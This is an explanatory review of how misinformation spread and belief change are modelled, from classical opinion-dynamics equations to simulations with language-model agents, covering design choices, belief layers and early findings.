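# Simulating misinformation spread and belief change with language-model agents: what the simulations capture and what they miss

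## Misinformation, belief and the models that came before language-model agents

A misinformation simulation is a computer model of a population in which a false claim circulates. Researchers use these models to study how the claim, and any correction that follows, might affect people's beliefs. These effects are hard to study in real populations because nobody can plant a rumour in half of a country's towns and compare the halves, and an experiment with a few hundred volunteers rarely lasts long enough for a claim to spread from person to person.

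For decades the usual tool was the agent-based model, a simulation in which many individual actors follow rules and the researcher observes the collective outcome. More recently, researchers have begun to replace the rules with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM agent is a language model prompted to act as one person, usually with a profile, a memory and a set of permitted actions such as posting or sharing. It takes in a post and replies in text and, when asked, states how far it "believes" the claim. To judge those statements, researchers need some idea of how people behave in the same position.

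### Terms

Definitions of misinformation differ on whether intent matters. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, use the word for false or misleading information that people may take to be true. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, a study of eye movements during reading, counts anything false or inaccurate, regardless of its source or motive. Buchanan, Perach and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in sharing false political information on social media*, distinguish falsehoods shared by mistake (misinformation) from falsehoods shared deliberately and with intent to harm (disinformation). The broad definition suits simulations best because they track the reader's belief, and the reader of a post usually cannot see the sender's motive.

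Exposure means that a person has seen a claim. Belief is the person's judgement of how true the claim is. Simulations record belief as a stance, a position on a numerical scale such as 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Sharing means passing the claim on. A correction is information given after a false claim to show that it is false, such as a fact-check, a warning label or a friend's rebuttal.

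Platform records contain a lot of information about how many people saw or shared a claim, but very little about how many believed it. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* addressed this gap by sending popular news articles to a panel of Americans within 48 hours of publication and asking whether each article's central claim was true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. The panel included 5,072 people who judged 139 articles, with about 90 people judging each one.

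### Repeated claims and corrected claims

Repetition makes claims seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They usually measure it in two sittings. Participants read a set of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then later rate the truth of a mix of repeated and new statements. The effect is the difference between the ratings of the two kinds. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. (Hedges' g, like Cohen's d below, expresses a difference in standard deviations.) The estimate is adjusted for small studies with weak results that seem to be missing from the literature. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory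 truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of showings.

Several details make the illusory truth effect hard to simulate. It occurs even in people who have the relevant knowledge, and it depends on how a statement is presented. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling a headline "disputed" did little to reduce the effect, while labelling it "false" removed it. Repetition also doesn't reliably make extremely implausible statements, or headlines phrased as questions, more believable. The leading explanation is that a statement is easier to process the second time, and people mistake this ease, known as fluency, for a sign of truth. Researchers have since looked for the effect in simulated participants, though it is unclear what in a language model would correspond to ease of processing.

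People rely less on a false claim after it is corrected, but they still rely on it to some extent. This is called the continued influence effect. In the classic task, participants read a report of a warehouse fire in 15 short messages. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) reran it online in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*. The sixth message implies that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders played a part in the fire, and the thirteenth tells some readers that the warehouse held no such materials. Readers then answer questions such as what might have caused the fumes. Those who read the correction still tend to mention paint and gas, sometimes even when they remember it.

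Prike and colleagues measured both how much a correction reduces reliance on a false claim and how much reliance remains. In one experiment, 604 people read short news reports, such as one about flight delays that an early passage blamed on black ice, and then rated several conclusions on scales from 0 to 10. Among people who answered immediately, a correction sharply reduced reliance on the false cause (d = 0.89), but they still relied on it more than in reports that contained the correction without the original claim (d = 0.37). Among people who answered a week later, this remaining gap was only d = 0.11 and no longer statistically significant. However, their reliance on the false cause was higher overall, and the correction reduced it by less (d = 0.39), so the smaller gap does not mean that the correction had become more effective.

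There are two main explanations for why a claim still influences people after it has been corrected. One is that people prefer a complete story with a wrong cause to an incomplete story. The other is that people remember both the claim and its correction, but the familiar claim comes to mind automatically while the correction takes effort to retrieve. The difference matters for simulation because the explanations suggest different remedies, such as supplying the true cause in the first case and reminding people of the correction in the second.

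*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) covered 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still had a small average effect after it was corrected (r = −0.05). Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the original falsehood. They worked less well when the falsehood came from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times, or when the correction arrived late.

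Researchers still dispute how well corrections of science misinformation work on average. An earlier meta-analysis of 75 studies by Chan and Albarracín estimated the effect at d = 0.11, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, object that this null result came from pooling two distinct types of effect into one estimate. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, say the analysis combined several lines of research, from debunking to continued influence, to judge the efficacy of debunking overall. The experiment by Prike and colleagues suggests that a correction's apparent effect can depend heavily on the comparison group. A correction looks strong when the people who received it are compared with people who saw the false claim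 uncorrected, but incomplete when they are compared with people who never saw the claim. Anyone who checks a simulated correction against human data has to make the same comparison in both the simulation and the human data.

### Sharing without believing

People also share claims they do not believe, or would not believe if they stopped to think. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) showed 853 American social media users 15 true and 15 false headlines about the pandemic. They randomly assigned each person to say either whether each headline was accurate or whether they would consider sharing it. Participants were much more likely to rate true headlines as accurate than false ones (d = 0.657), but only slightly more willing to share them (d = 0.121). For the false headlines, 32.4% more people were willing to share them than rated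 them accurate. Because separate groups answered the two questions, the study does not show that any one person would share a headline against their own judgement. But it does mean that researchers cannot infer what a population will share from what it believes.

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, explain the gap by inattention. In their model, the value that a person gets from sharing a post x is

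U(x) = −a₁β₁F(x) + a₂β₂C₂(x) + … + aₖβₖCₖ(x)

where F(x) records whether the post is false and the C terms record its other qualities, such as humour or political fit. Each β is how much the person cares about that quality. Each a is 1 if the person is attending to the quality at that moment and 0 if not, and people can attend to only a few at once. The higher U is, the likelier they are to share. Suppose that someone dislikes spreading falsehoods with a strength of 3 and likes politically agreeable posts with a strength of 2. Faced with a false but agreeable headline, and attending to both qualities, they get −3 + 2 = −1 and scroll past. If only the politics has their attention they get +2 and may well share it, with no change in what they believe or value.

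The evidence for this account is good, though much of it comes from one group. Across 20 of that group's experiments, with 26,863 participants in the United States, prompting people to think about accuracy widened the gap between their sharing of true and false content by 72%. This suggests that not everyone who shares falsehoods does so knowingly. But in four samples, Buchanan and colleagues found that between 9% and 13% of respondents admitted to sharing a political story they thought at the time was made up, and between 16% and 26% said they had shared one they only later found to be false. These percentages are rough at best, because they are based on self-reports and one of the samples consisted entirely of Trump voters.

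Researchers therefore treat susceptibility to misinformation as two outcomes, the tendency to believe false claims and the willingness to share them, and surveys of simulated respondents now measure how strongly the two correlate. A simulation whose agents share only what they believe would leave out people who share false claims through inattention and people who share them knowing they are false.

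### Models in which a belief is a number

Epidemic models treat a claim as an infection. At any moment a fraction S of the population is susceptible (has not taken up the claim), a fraction I is infected (is spreading it) and a fraction R has recovered (has stopped). The fractions change according to

dS/dt = −λSI,  dI/dt = λSI − δI,  dR/dt = δI

where λ is the rate at which contact with spreaders converts susceptible people and δ is the rate at which spreaders give up. At the start, when nearly everyone is susceptible, the claim takes off if λ is larger than δ. With λ = 0.3 and δ = 0.1 per day, each early spreader recruits about three others before stopping. A fact-check that doubles δ to 0.2 brings that down to 1.5, which slows the claim but does not stop it.

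*Opinion dynamics*, a long review by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), describes the simplest social contagion as an opinion with two possible values, one of which spreads through contact. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but "infected" has to cover both believing and sharing. The model has no separate compartment for people who forward a hoax as a joke, or for people who believe it and keep quiet. Modellers can add those compartments, but then they have to find transition rates for them too.

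Other models place each person's opinion on a continuous scale. In the simplest, the DeGroot model, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at time t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to j, with each person's weights adding up to 1. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) states that the group reaches consensus if and only if some power of the weight matrix has a column with no zeros. This means that at least one person's opinion must eventually reach everybody, directly or through others. That condition is easy to satisfy in a connected network, so the model predicts agreement far more often than real societies reach it.

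The Friedkin-Johnsen rule, which *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (2019) traces to papers of 1990 and 1999, accounts for lasting disagreement by adding stubbornness:

xᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − sᵢ) xᵢ(0)

The number sᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how open the person is to influence, and xᵢ(0) is their starting opinion. If someone starts at 0.2, has s = 0.5 and gives all their weight to neighbours who stay at 0.8, they move to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 and remain there, because their starting opinion keeps half the weight in every round. With s = 1, the rule becomes DeGroot averaging and they would move all the way to 0.8.

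Bounded confidence models get disagreement in another way, by letting people ignore opinions too far from their own. Person i moves only if the gap to person j is smaller than a threshold ε:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ[xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)]  if |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)| < ε; otherwise xᵢ stays put

where μ sets how much of the gap the person closes. Let an agent at 0.2 have a threshold of 0.3 and move halfway (μ = 0.5). A neighbour at 0.4 is 0.2 away, inside the threshold, so the agent moves to 0.3. A neighbour at 0.9 is 0.7 away and has no effect whatever. The order of meetings can matter. A neighbour at 0.55 would have been out of reach at the start, with a gap of 0.35, but after the move to 0.3 the gap is only 0.25 and the agent listens.

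*Opinion formation and distribution in a bounded confidence model on various networks* (2017) connects the threshold with selective exposure, people's habit of favouring information that supports their views and neglecting the rest. It also warns that the choice of model and parameters in the field remains largely arbitrary, and that different choices can give qualitatively different results.

### What the numbers left out

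All of these models reduce a message to a number or a contact. A grieving parent's post and a government press release have the same effect if both are assigned 0.4. In studies of people, however, wording and source matter. The label "false" works where "disputed" does not, and a coherent correction works better than an incoherent one. Starnini and colleagues note that traditional models have largely not dealt with opinions expressed as text. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical models as having no notion of language.

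Language models seemed to supply this. A researcher can give an LLM agent the actual text of a rumour and its fact-check, along with a description of the reader it should simulate, without having to set in advance how much the fact-check will change that reader's belief.

Some researchers have kept the old rules for updating opinions and used language models only to write and score messages. In *Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation*, Qasmi, Naseem and Nasim (2025) had one LLM write misinformation, another rebut it and a third score the potency of each message, while a bounded confidence rule moved the opinions of 50 simulated people. The scores were unreliable. When two LLM judges scored the same messages, their agreement (an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.085 to 0.625 depending on the condition. The rule as printed also pushes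 neighbouring opinions apart, when it should draw them together. If the code does the same, that could by itself explain why wider confidence thresholds left this population more polarised, whereas in standard bounded confidence models they favour consensus.

Akbar and colleagues stored each agent's belief outside the language model, as a probability. One LLM call put the belief into words, another converted the words back into a number, and a fixed formula updated every listener. The topic was an invented policy question, chosen so that the models would have no strong view on it. Twenty easily persuaded agents with an average opinion of 0.50 should have settled near 0.50. They did with GPT-5.4 and settled at 0.44 with its smaller version, but they ended at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. The formula was the same in every case, but small one-sided errors in putting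 beliefs into words and reading them back had accumulated over the rounds. In an ordinary simulation, with no separate record of belief, the resulting shift would have looked like an effect of persuasion.

### Three levels of match

A simulation can match the collective pattern in a human population, such as the share of people who believe a claim after a month. It can also match individual answers, meaning what a particular person would say about the claim, or the process that leads that person from the message to the answer. That process might involve familiarity, trust in the source or a failure to think about accuracy. Each kind of match needs a different human benchmark, which is the human data researchers compare the simulation with. Platform activity and polls can test the collective pattern, but testing individual answers requires data on the same people. Randomised experiments come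 closest to testing the process because researchers change one thing and record what follows.

A simulation can match the overall pattern while getting every individual wrong. If two people hold stances of 0.2 and 0.8 and the simulation assigns them 0.8 and 0.2, the average is exactly right but each individual is off by 0.6. Correct individual answers can also mislead, because an agent may reach them for the wrong reason. An LLM agent that rejects a rumour after reading a fact-check may have been persuaded by it, in whatever sense that word applies, or it may have already learned from its training data that the rumour was false, in which case the fact-check had no effect.

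The older models show why the process by which opinions change matters in practice. Friedkin-Johnsen and bounded confidence rules can both produce a population that stays divided, so a researcher could not tell from the division alone which rule had produced it. But the rules can predict different responses when a person with an opinion of 0.2 sees a fact-check at 0.9. Under bounded confidence with a threshold of 0.3, the person does not move. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, with s = 0.5, a starting opinion of 0.2 and all the weight on the fact-check, the person moves to 0.55. A health agency deciding whether to pay for the fact-check would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which model it used, even if both fit its existing data equally well.

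## How a simulation with language-model agents is built

Most simulations with LLM agents follow the same steps. The researcher gives each agent a persona (a description of the person it should act as) and a starting stance, and links the agents in a network. In each round, a program assembles a feed of recent posts for every active agent and sends it to the language model with the agent's persona. The model returns an action, such as sharing, liking, commenting or flagging, often with a written message and an updated stance. The program stores the replies, passes any messages to the agents' neighbours and begins the next round.

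The language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program must insert everything that distinguishes one agent from another, including its past, into the prompt as text. Seemingly minor decisions, such as how to lay out a persona, can therefore change what the whole population does. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how several such decisions affected 100 agents that discussed AI regulation for 15 rounds. Suppose a simulation with a similar prompt includes an agent called Marta, and a false claim is spreading through her network that a cut onion beside the bed draws the flu virus out of the air.

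### Writing the persona

Marta's persona might be that of a 58-year-old who runs a bakery, has 40 followers and distrusts drug companies. Some researchers draw such traits at random. The 50 agents in *MTOS* (2025), a simulation of discussions on several topics, had random ages, genders and personality traits, and were numbered rather than named to avoid possible bias from names. Random draws produce variety but don't reflect how traits correlate in real people.

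In *Ahead of the Spread*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead derived personas from real social media comments. Their simulation helps a classifier detect fake news early. They grouped news stories by topic, then grouped the comments on each topic by viewpoint and created a persona from each group. Marta could represent the home-remedy enthusiasts who reply to health stories. This method ties personas to reactions that people actually had, but it leaves out people who read without commenting.

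The same facts can also be written into the prompt in different forms. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) distinguishes a direct instruction ("You are a Hispanic woman"), a third-person description ("Think of a Hispanic woman") and an interview in which the persona answers questions about herself. Ye, Cao and colleagues compared a bulleted persona with a prose version of the same information. With GPT-5.2, agents took the same type of action in 99.7% of matched decisions but directed it at the same user in only 55.1%. Two runs of an identical prompt would also differ to some extent, because the model samples its words and the feeds drift apart. But across 30 pairs of runs, the network as a whole differed consistently between the two formats. Agents with prose personas interacted more with users who disagreed with them, and stance assortativity (how far agents keep to their own side)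 was 0.194 lower. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the same change made almost no difference to assortativity.

The effect of a format is hard to predict. The same researchers had pairs of agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player chooses between cooperating and exploiting the other. Rewriting a short prose persona as a bulleted list cut GPT-5.2's cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%, while a table with the same content left it at about 97%.

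A prompt can ask the model to be Marta or to predict what someone like Marta would do. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared the two approaches using posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and credit replies that change it. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each containing one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. Eight models judged every reply both as the poster and as an outside observer, and all eight were harder to persuade as observers. Judging by its error rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted roughly 80% of the replies as the poster and 20% as an observer, although half had changed the real poster's mind. The choice of perspective could therefore greatly change how persuasive the same fact-check appears in a simulation.

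### Setting the starting stance

Marta starts at 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, so she is slightly inclined to believe the onion claim. Researchers can draw this number at random, choose it to fit a scenario or take it from a survey. In the misinformation game by Qasmi and colleagues, 40% of the population starts out against the conspiracy theory and 20% in favour, because believers are usually a minority on social media.

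Starting each agent with a real person's measured stance ties the agent to that person, and it can account for much of a simulation's apparent accuracy. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) used records of 2,495 people who gave their opinion before and after an online discussion. Of these, 1,379 gave exactly the same opinion both times, so a simulation that never changed anyone's starting stance would correctly predict the final stance of 55% of the people.

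### Building the network and the feed

The network determines whose posts Marta can see. Some researchers let every agent hear from every other agent, while Ye, Cao and colleagues gave each agent about eight links on average and a few agents many more, as on real platforms. Their results depended on how many links joined like-minded agents at the start and which side the best-connected agents were on. Real networks also differ in these ways, so this sensitivity may not be a flaw, but the conclusions apply only to networks like those simulated.

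Each round, the program selects the posts that Marta sees. In the same study, doubling the feed from five posts to ten had little effect. Raising an agent's chance of being active each round from 0.3 to 0.5 had a larger effect, increasing assortativity by 0.068 to 0.108 in all four models. The researchers regarded this setting as an implementation detail.

The order of posts may also matter. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that language models are sensitive to recency, so a fact-check at the end of the feed could influence an agent more than the same fact-check at the top. Shuffling the feed from run to run would at least keep the order from favouring one side.

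### One round

In round 3, the program might send the model this prompt on Marta's behalf:

> You are Marta, 58. You run a bakery, have 40 followers and distrust drug companies. Your current belief in the onion claim is 0.60, where 0 means certainly false and 1 means certainly true. Last round you liked a post about home remedies.
>
> Your feed:
>
> [1] Your sister: "Put a cut onion by the bed. It pulls the flu virus out of the air. Nobody here has been ill all winter."
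>
> [2] A neighbour: "Trying this tonight!"
>
> [3] A health news page: "False. Onions do not absorb viruses from the air. Flu spreads from infected people."
>
> Choose one action: share, like, comment, flag or do nothing. Give the number of the post it applies to, any message you write, your new belief from 0 to 1 and a brief reason.

The program then extracts the answers and files them:

| Recorded item | Value in round 3 |
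|---|---|
| Stance before | 0.60 |
| Action | Comment on post 3 |
| Message | "My sister swears by it and she's never ill. Still, maybe I'll get the jab too." |
| Stance after | 0.45 |
| Belief update | −0.15 |
| Reason | "The news page sounds sure, but I trust my sister." |

In round 4, Marta's comment appears in her neighbours' feeds and may affect their stances. The reason is also generated text, so it does not establish what produced the number.

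Marta reports leaning slightly against the claim, but a reader of her comment might well think she still believes it. Researchers who ask for a number would record 0.45, while those who infer stance from text might record 0.60 or more. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) infers stance from text with sentiment analysis, which usually scores how positive or negative a text is. Tone can be a poor guide to stance, since an angry post about the rumour and an angry post about the fact-check may get the same score. *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of opinion diversity in simulations, instead uses a separate language model to extract opinion statements from each response.

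The scale used to record beliefs also affects the results. In *Social Opinions Prediction Utilizes Fusing Dynamics Equation with LLM-based Agents*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) allowed their model only three answers (support, neutral and oppose) because they expected a finer scale to yield different scores for similar messages. On that scale, Marta would probably have counted as neutral both before and after, so her belief update would not have been recorded. Ye, Cao and colleagues also suggest testing the order of instructions, since an agent that writes its reply first may then report a stance to match it.

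Temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, has no agreed value. Chen and colleagues used 0.1, Qasmi and colleagues used 0.5, and Yang and colleagues used 0.7. Akbar and colleagues used 0.9 for the model that writes their agents' comments. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) keeps it at 1.0, the usual commercial default, and leaves open whether another value would change how readily agents conform. At a low temperature, two agents with the same prompt will give nearly the same answer, so the population may look more uniform than a human one.

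Finally, the model may refuse. Developers train commercial models to avoid spreading health misinformation, so a model asked to repeat the onion claim as Marta might give a warning or no usable answer. The program still has to record a result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, Ye, Cao and colleagues retried an unreadable answer once and then counted it as a choice to exploit the other player. If a misinformation simulation similarly recorded refusals as "do nothing", the population would look more cautious about sharing than the personas imply, and the researcher might wrongly credit the fact-check with the difference. A partial refusal is harder to detect, for example when the agent shares the rumour but adds a sceptical remark that a real person like Marta would never have written.

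### Storing memory

After the round, the program saves what Marta saw and did. The simplest memory is a window of recent rounds copied into the next prompt. When Ye, Cao and colleagues lengthened the window from two rounds to four, assortativity rose by between 0.063 and 0.092 in three of the four models but did not reliably change in GPT-5.2.

Suppose Marta's memory covers two rounds. The fact-check from round 3 is still in her prompt in rounds 4 and 5 but is gone by round 6. From then on, it can influence her only through its earlier effect on her stance. If her sister keeps reposting the claim, Marta's belief may rise again. This could look like the continued influence effect, but the cause would be the length of her memory window.

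Other designs are more elaborate. Gu and colleagues give their agents a short-term and a long-term memory. The program searches the short-term memory for the past items most similar to the new one. The long-term memory holds periodic summaries, from which outdated material drops out. The dialogue simulation that uses sentiment analysis keeps each agent's initial stance throughout, which produces anchoring as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. This design makes the agents stubborn, so their stubbornness is not evidence that language models are stubborn in the way people are.

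### Leaving the update to the model

In Marta's round, the language model itself supplied the new stance. This is the simplest design, and it requires no theory of persuasion. Some simulations don't represent opinions explicitly, an option Starnini and colleagues describe for simulations of social media. An agent's opinion then exists only in what the agent writes and does.

However, nobody can tell why an agent's stance changed. Marta's drop to 0.45 might come from the fact-check, from the model's training on text about viruses, or from a tendency to agree with the latest text in its prompt. The researcher also can't set how open she is to persuasion, except by adding words such as "stubborn" to the persona, which the model may not apply consistently.

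### Letting a rule move the opinions

Language models can write the messages while a mathematical rule updates the simulated people's opinions, as in the game by Qasmi and colleagues. The simulated people don't read the messages, and a bounded confidence rule moves their opinions along a scale from −1 to 1. Anyone above 0.5 counts as a follower of "red", the agent that writes misinformation, and anyone below −0.5 as a follower of its opponent, "blue". The topics range from a flat Earth to a Moon made of cake. A judge model scores each message's potency based on its clarity, evidence, relevance and impact. Red's strongest messages risk rejection by the population, and blue's use up more of a limited budget. After each round, both agents learn how many followers they have gained or lost and can adjust their messages.

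With a confidence threshold of 0.3, blue's share stayed at its initial 40% over 100 rounds. With a threshold of 0.9, it reached 50%, while red's rose from 20% to 38%. An early burst of high-potency rebuttals raised blue's peak to 52% but quickly depleted its budget. These figures provide little evidence about real debunking. The judging was inconsistent, the update rule appears to contain a sign error, and the printed rule omits potency, using only the opinions of two neighbours and the threshold. The published description therefore does not make clear how a more potent rebuttal would change an agent's opinion, although the language models were added to study the effect of messages.

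Yao and colleagues let the language model and the rule share the decision. Their simulation of the Chinese platform Weibo divides users into opinion leaders, whom a language model plays, and followers, who obey equations. A leader's new stance is

new stance = q × (stance from the rule) + (1 − q) × (stance from the model)

on a scale from −1 to 1, where the rule draws leaders towards neighbours with similar views and q sets its weight. Suppose that a rumour has just been debunked. The rule, which knows only the neighbours' opinions, gives 0.4, and the model, which has read the news, gives −1. With q = 0.5, the leader turns against the rumour, at −0.3. With q = 0.8, the leader still leans towards it, at 0.12.

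Followers also drift towards neutrality. In most rounds, the program multiplies a follower's stance O by e^(−0.5|O|), so a stance of 0.6 would become 0.44. The researchers added this decay after seeing public opinion fade in their Weibo data. They also tuned the parameters to improve the correlation with real opinion, and released the simulated debunking at the time of the real one. The simulated curves then correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with opinion in four real controversies, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 for language models alone. The equations can therefore reproduce the curves, but because the researchers built in the fading, the match cannot explain why real users lost interest.

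### Keeping a belief state beside the model

The belief layer by Akbar and colleagues, which stores beliefs outside the language model, keeps two running totals for each agent: α for evidence in favour of a claim and β for evidence against it. The agent's belief is b = α / (α + β). The model that turns messages back into numbers, called the appraiser, scores each one from e = 0 (fully against the claim) to e = 1 (fully for it). The totals then change as follows:

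α′ = α₀ + γ(α − α₀) + e

β′ = β₀ + γ(β − β₀) + (1 − e)

α₀ and β₀ are the agent's starting totals. Their sum, κ, measures stubbornness, because one new message hardly changes a large total. The forgetting factor γ, which the researchers set at 0.7, reduces the weight of older messages but leaves the starting totals unchanged.

If Marta has κ = 4 and a starting belief of 0.60, then α₀ = 2.4 and β₀ = 1.6. Her sister's post, scored at e = 0.9, raises the totals to 3.3 and 1.7 and her belief to 0.66. The fact-check, scored at e = 0.1, then changes the totals to 3.13 and 2.57 and lowers her belief to 0.55. If she had seen the fact-check first, her final belief would have been 0.59, because the more recent message counts for more. With κ = 16 and the original order, it would have been 0.58.

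Forgetting also determines whether disagreement can last. If an agent hears messages with the same average score for long enough, its belief settles at

b* = λb₀ + (1 − λ)ē, where λ = κ(1 − γ) / [κ(1 − γ) + 1]

and b₀ is the starting belief and ē the average score. This matches the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, with λ as the permanent weight on the starting opinion. For κ = 16 and γ = 0.7, λ is 0.83. If γ is 1, so that nothing fades, λ is 0 and the population moves to consensus however stubborn its members are.

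The recovery test checks whether an agent's stubbornness, κ, can still be detected when agents communicate their beliefs in words. The researchers assigned values of κ from 0.5 to 32, ran the conversations and then tried to estimate κ from how far listeners' beliefs moved. They used the speaker's stored belief instead of the appraiser's score, so the estimate could succeed only if the speaker's words conveyed that belief and the appraiser read it correctly. Each of four language models produced 14,000 messages. For every model, the estimates ranked the values of κ correctly but were generally too low. For agents with κ = 32, for example, the estimates were between 25 and 30.

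This is good evidence that a researcher can set an agent's stubbornness and have it survive the translation into words and back. It doesn't show how people change their beliefs, because the researchers chose both the rule and the values of κ and used no human data. The test could succeed even if people's beliefs change in a completely different way, for example if they ignore any source they distrust.

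The appraiser also discards much of the information that language was supposed to add. The researchers calibrated it on 100 model-written statements that one person had labelled for strength of stance, so a well-sourced fact-check and a flat denial could receive the same score. The rule also excludes some outcomes in advance. Akbar and colleagues prove that a committed minority can shift the majority only smoothly under this rule, but they cite experiments in which the minority tipped the whole group once the minority was large enough.

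The Belief Engine of Yang and colleagues is a similar layer that has faced a human test. It breaks messages into separate arguments, scores each one's strength s from 0 to 1 and adds them up:

L = Σ pᵢ ln(1 + sᵢgᵢ),  S = 2 / (1 + e^(−L)) − 1

where p is +1 for an argument in favour and −1 for one against, and S is the stance from −1 to 1. The weight g is called anchoring for the agent's initial arguments and uptake for those it hears later. Suppose that Marta starts with one argument for the onion, with strength 0.8 and anchoring 0.8, and then reads a fact-check with strength 0.9. With an uptake of 0.4, she still leans slightly towards the claim (S = 0.09). With an uptake of 1, she leans slightly against it (S = −0.07).

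The Belief Engine keeps only the stronger of two near-identical arguments, so hearing the onion claim five times has no more effect on an agent than hearing its best version once, and the agent cannot show the illusory truth effect. The Bayesian layer instead counts every repetition as fresh evidence, even when people would find the claim absurd.

To test the Belief Engine against people, the researchers gave it the arguments that each of the 2,495 discussion participants received. Its typical error in predicting their final stance was 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.489 for a forecast that nobody would change. It did much better for people who moved in the direction of the arguments (0.395 against 0.718), but only with settings chosen for that group, whose members can be identified only after the discussion.

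In a separate test without people, pairs of agents began 1.5 points apart on the same scale and debated for 15 rounds. They ended 0.53 apart with the Belief Engine and 1.12 apart when the language model revised its own stance. The update method alone can therefore determine whether discussion appears to bring people together in a simulation.

### Cost and scale

Each agent's turn requires at least one call to a language model. With 100 agents, 15 rounds and a 30% chance of activity in each round, one run takes about 450 calls. Thirty runs, enough to tell a real difference from chance, take about 13,500, and the researcher must pay for that many again for each new condition or model. Longer feeds and memories make every call more expensive. A small model on the researcher's own computer, like the one in *MTOS*, costs less but may play its roles less well.

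Several designs reduce the number of model calls by using language models for only part of the simulation. Yao and colleagues simulate nine followers for every opinion leader and use equations for the followers, who make up 90% of the population. Someone like Marta would be a follower. Followers cannot influence leaders in this design, so a rumour she started could never reach them. How far a fact-check moved her would depend on a parameter, without any model reading the text. This may be acceptable for forecasting the overall mood, but it removes most of what a study of ordinary people's susceptibility is meant to examine.

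Gu and colleagues reduce the number of language-model calls by simulating only some stories. A lightweight classifier first assesses each story from its text, and agents spread only the stories it classifies with low confidence. The researchers, too, treat influential users separately. They model a group of "verifier" agents on the top 5% of users by influence, and only these agents can check facts or issue public warnings.

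In the Bayesian layer, the appraiser reads each message once and passes the same score to all 19 listeners, so the recovery test needed only 14,000 readings to produce 266,000 belief updates. The drawback is that every listener understands a message in the same way. Marta's distrust of drug companies could make her slower to change her mind in general, but it could not make her discount a fact-check because it came from a drug company.

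The OASIS platform can simulate up to a million agents, but for a given number of model calls, a larger population means fewer runs. The 13,500 calls that cover 100 agents in thirty runs would cover 3,000 agents in a single run, and from a single run researchers cannot tell whether a rumour died out because of the fact-check or by chance.

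## What simulated populations do with false claims and corrections

### Drift towards the accurate answer

The first researchers to have LLM agents discuss false claims had trouble getting the agents to keep believing them. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had groups of ten GPT-3.5 agents discuss 15 topics with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. Each agent had a persona and a starting opinion between −2 (strongly disagrees with the claim) and +2 (strongly agrees). At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, another read it and reacted, and a separate model turned the reaction into a number.

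Opinions averaged zero at the start. By the end, they averaged −1.33 in groups discussing a false claim and +0.52 in groups discussing a true one. Even when all ten agents began with a strong belief that global warming is a hoax, they finished at −1.3. But the wording of the claim mattered. When the agents began by strongly rejecting the statement that global warming is real, which amounts to the same view, they moved only from −2 to −1.2. Chuang and colleagues speculate that training prepares models to refute falsehoods more than to affirm truths.

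Agents that never spoke to each other drifted in the same direction when the researchers asked for their opinion ten times. Much of the apparent persuasion was therefore probably agents moving from their personas' views toward the model's own answer.

The researchers then told the agents to show confirmation bias. In the strong version, the prompt told them to believe only information that supported their views and to dismiss everything else. For false claims, the final opinions had a standard deviation of 1.24, compared with 0.60 without the instruction. The researchers describe this as fragmentation like that in classical models. But the starting opinions already had a standard deviation of 1.49, so the instruction reduced the agents' convergence rather than splitting a united group. The agents were also roughly following the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about how confirmation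 bias affects people.

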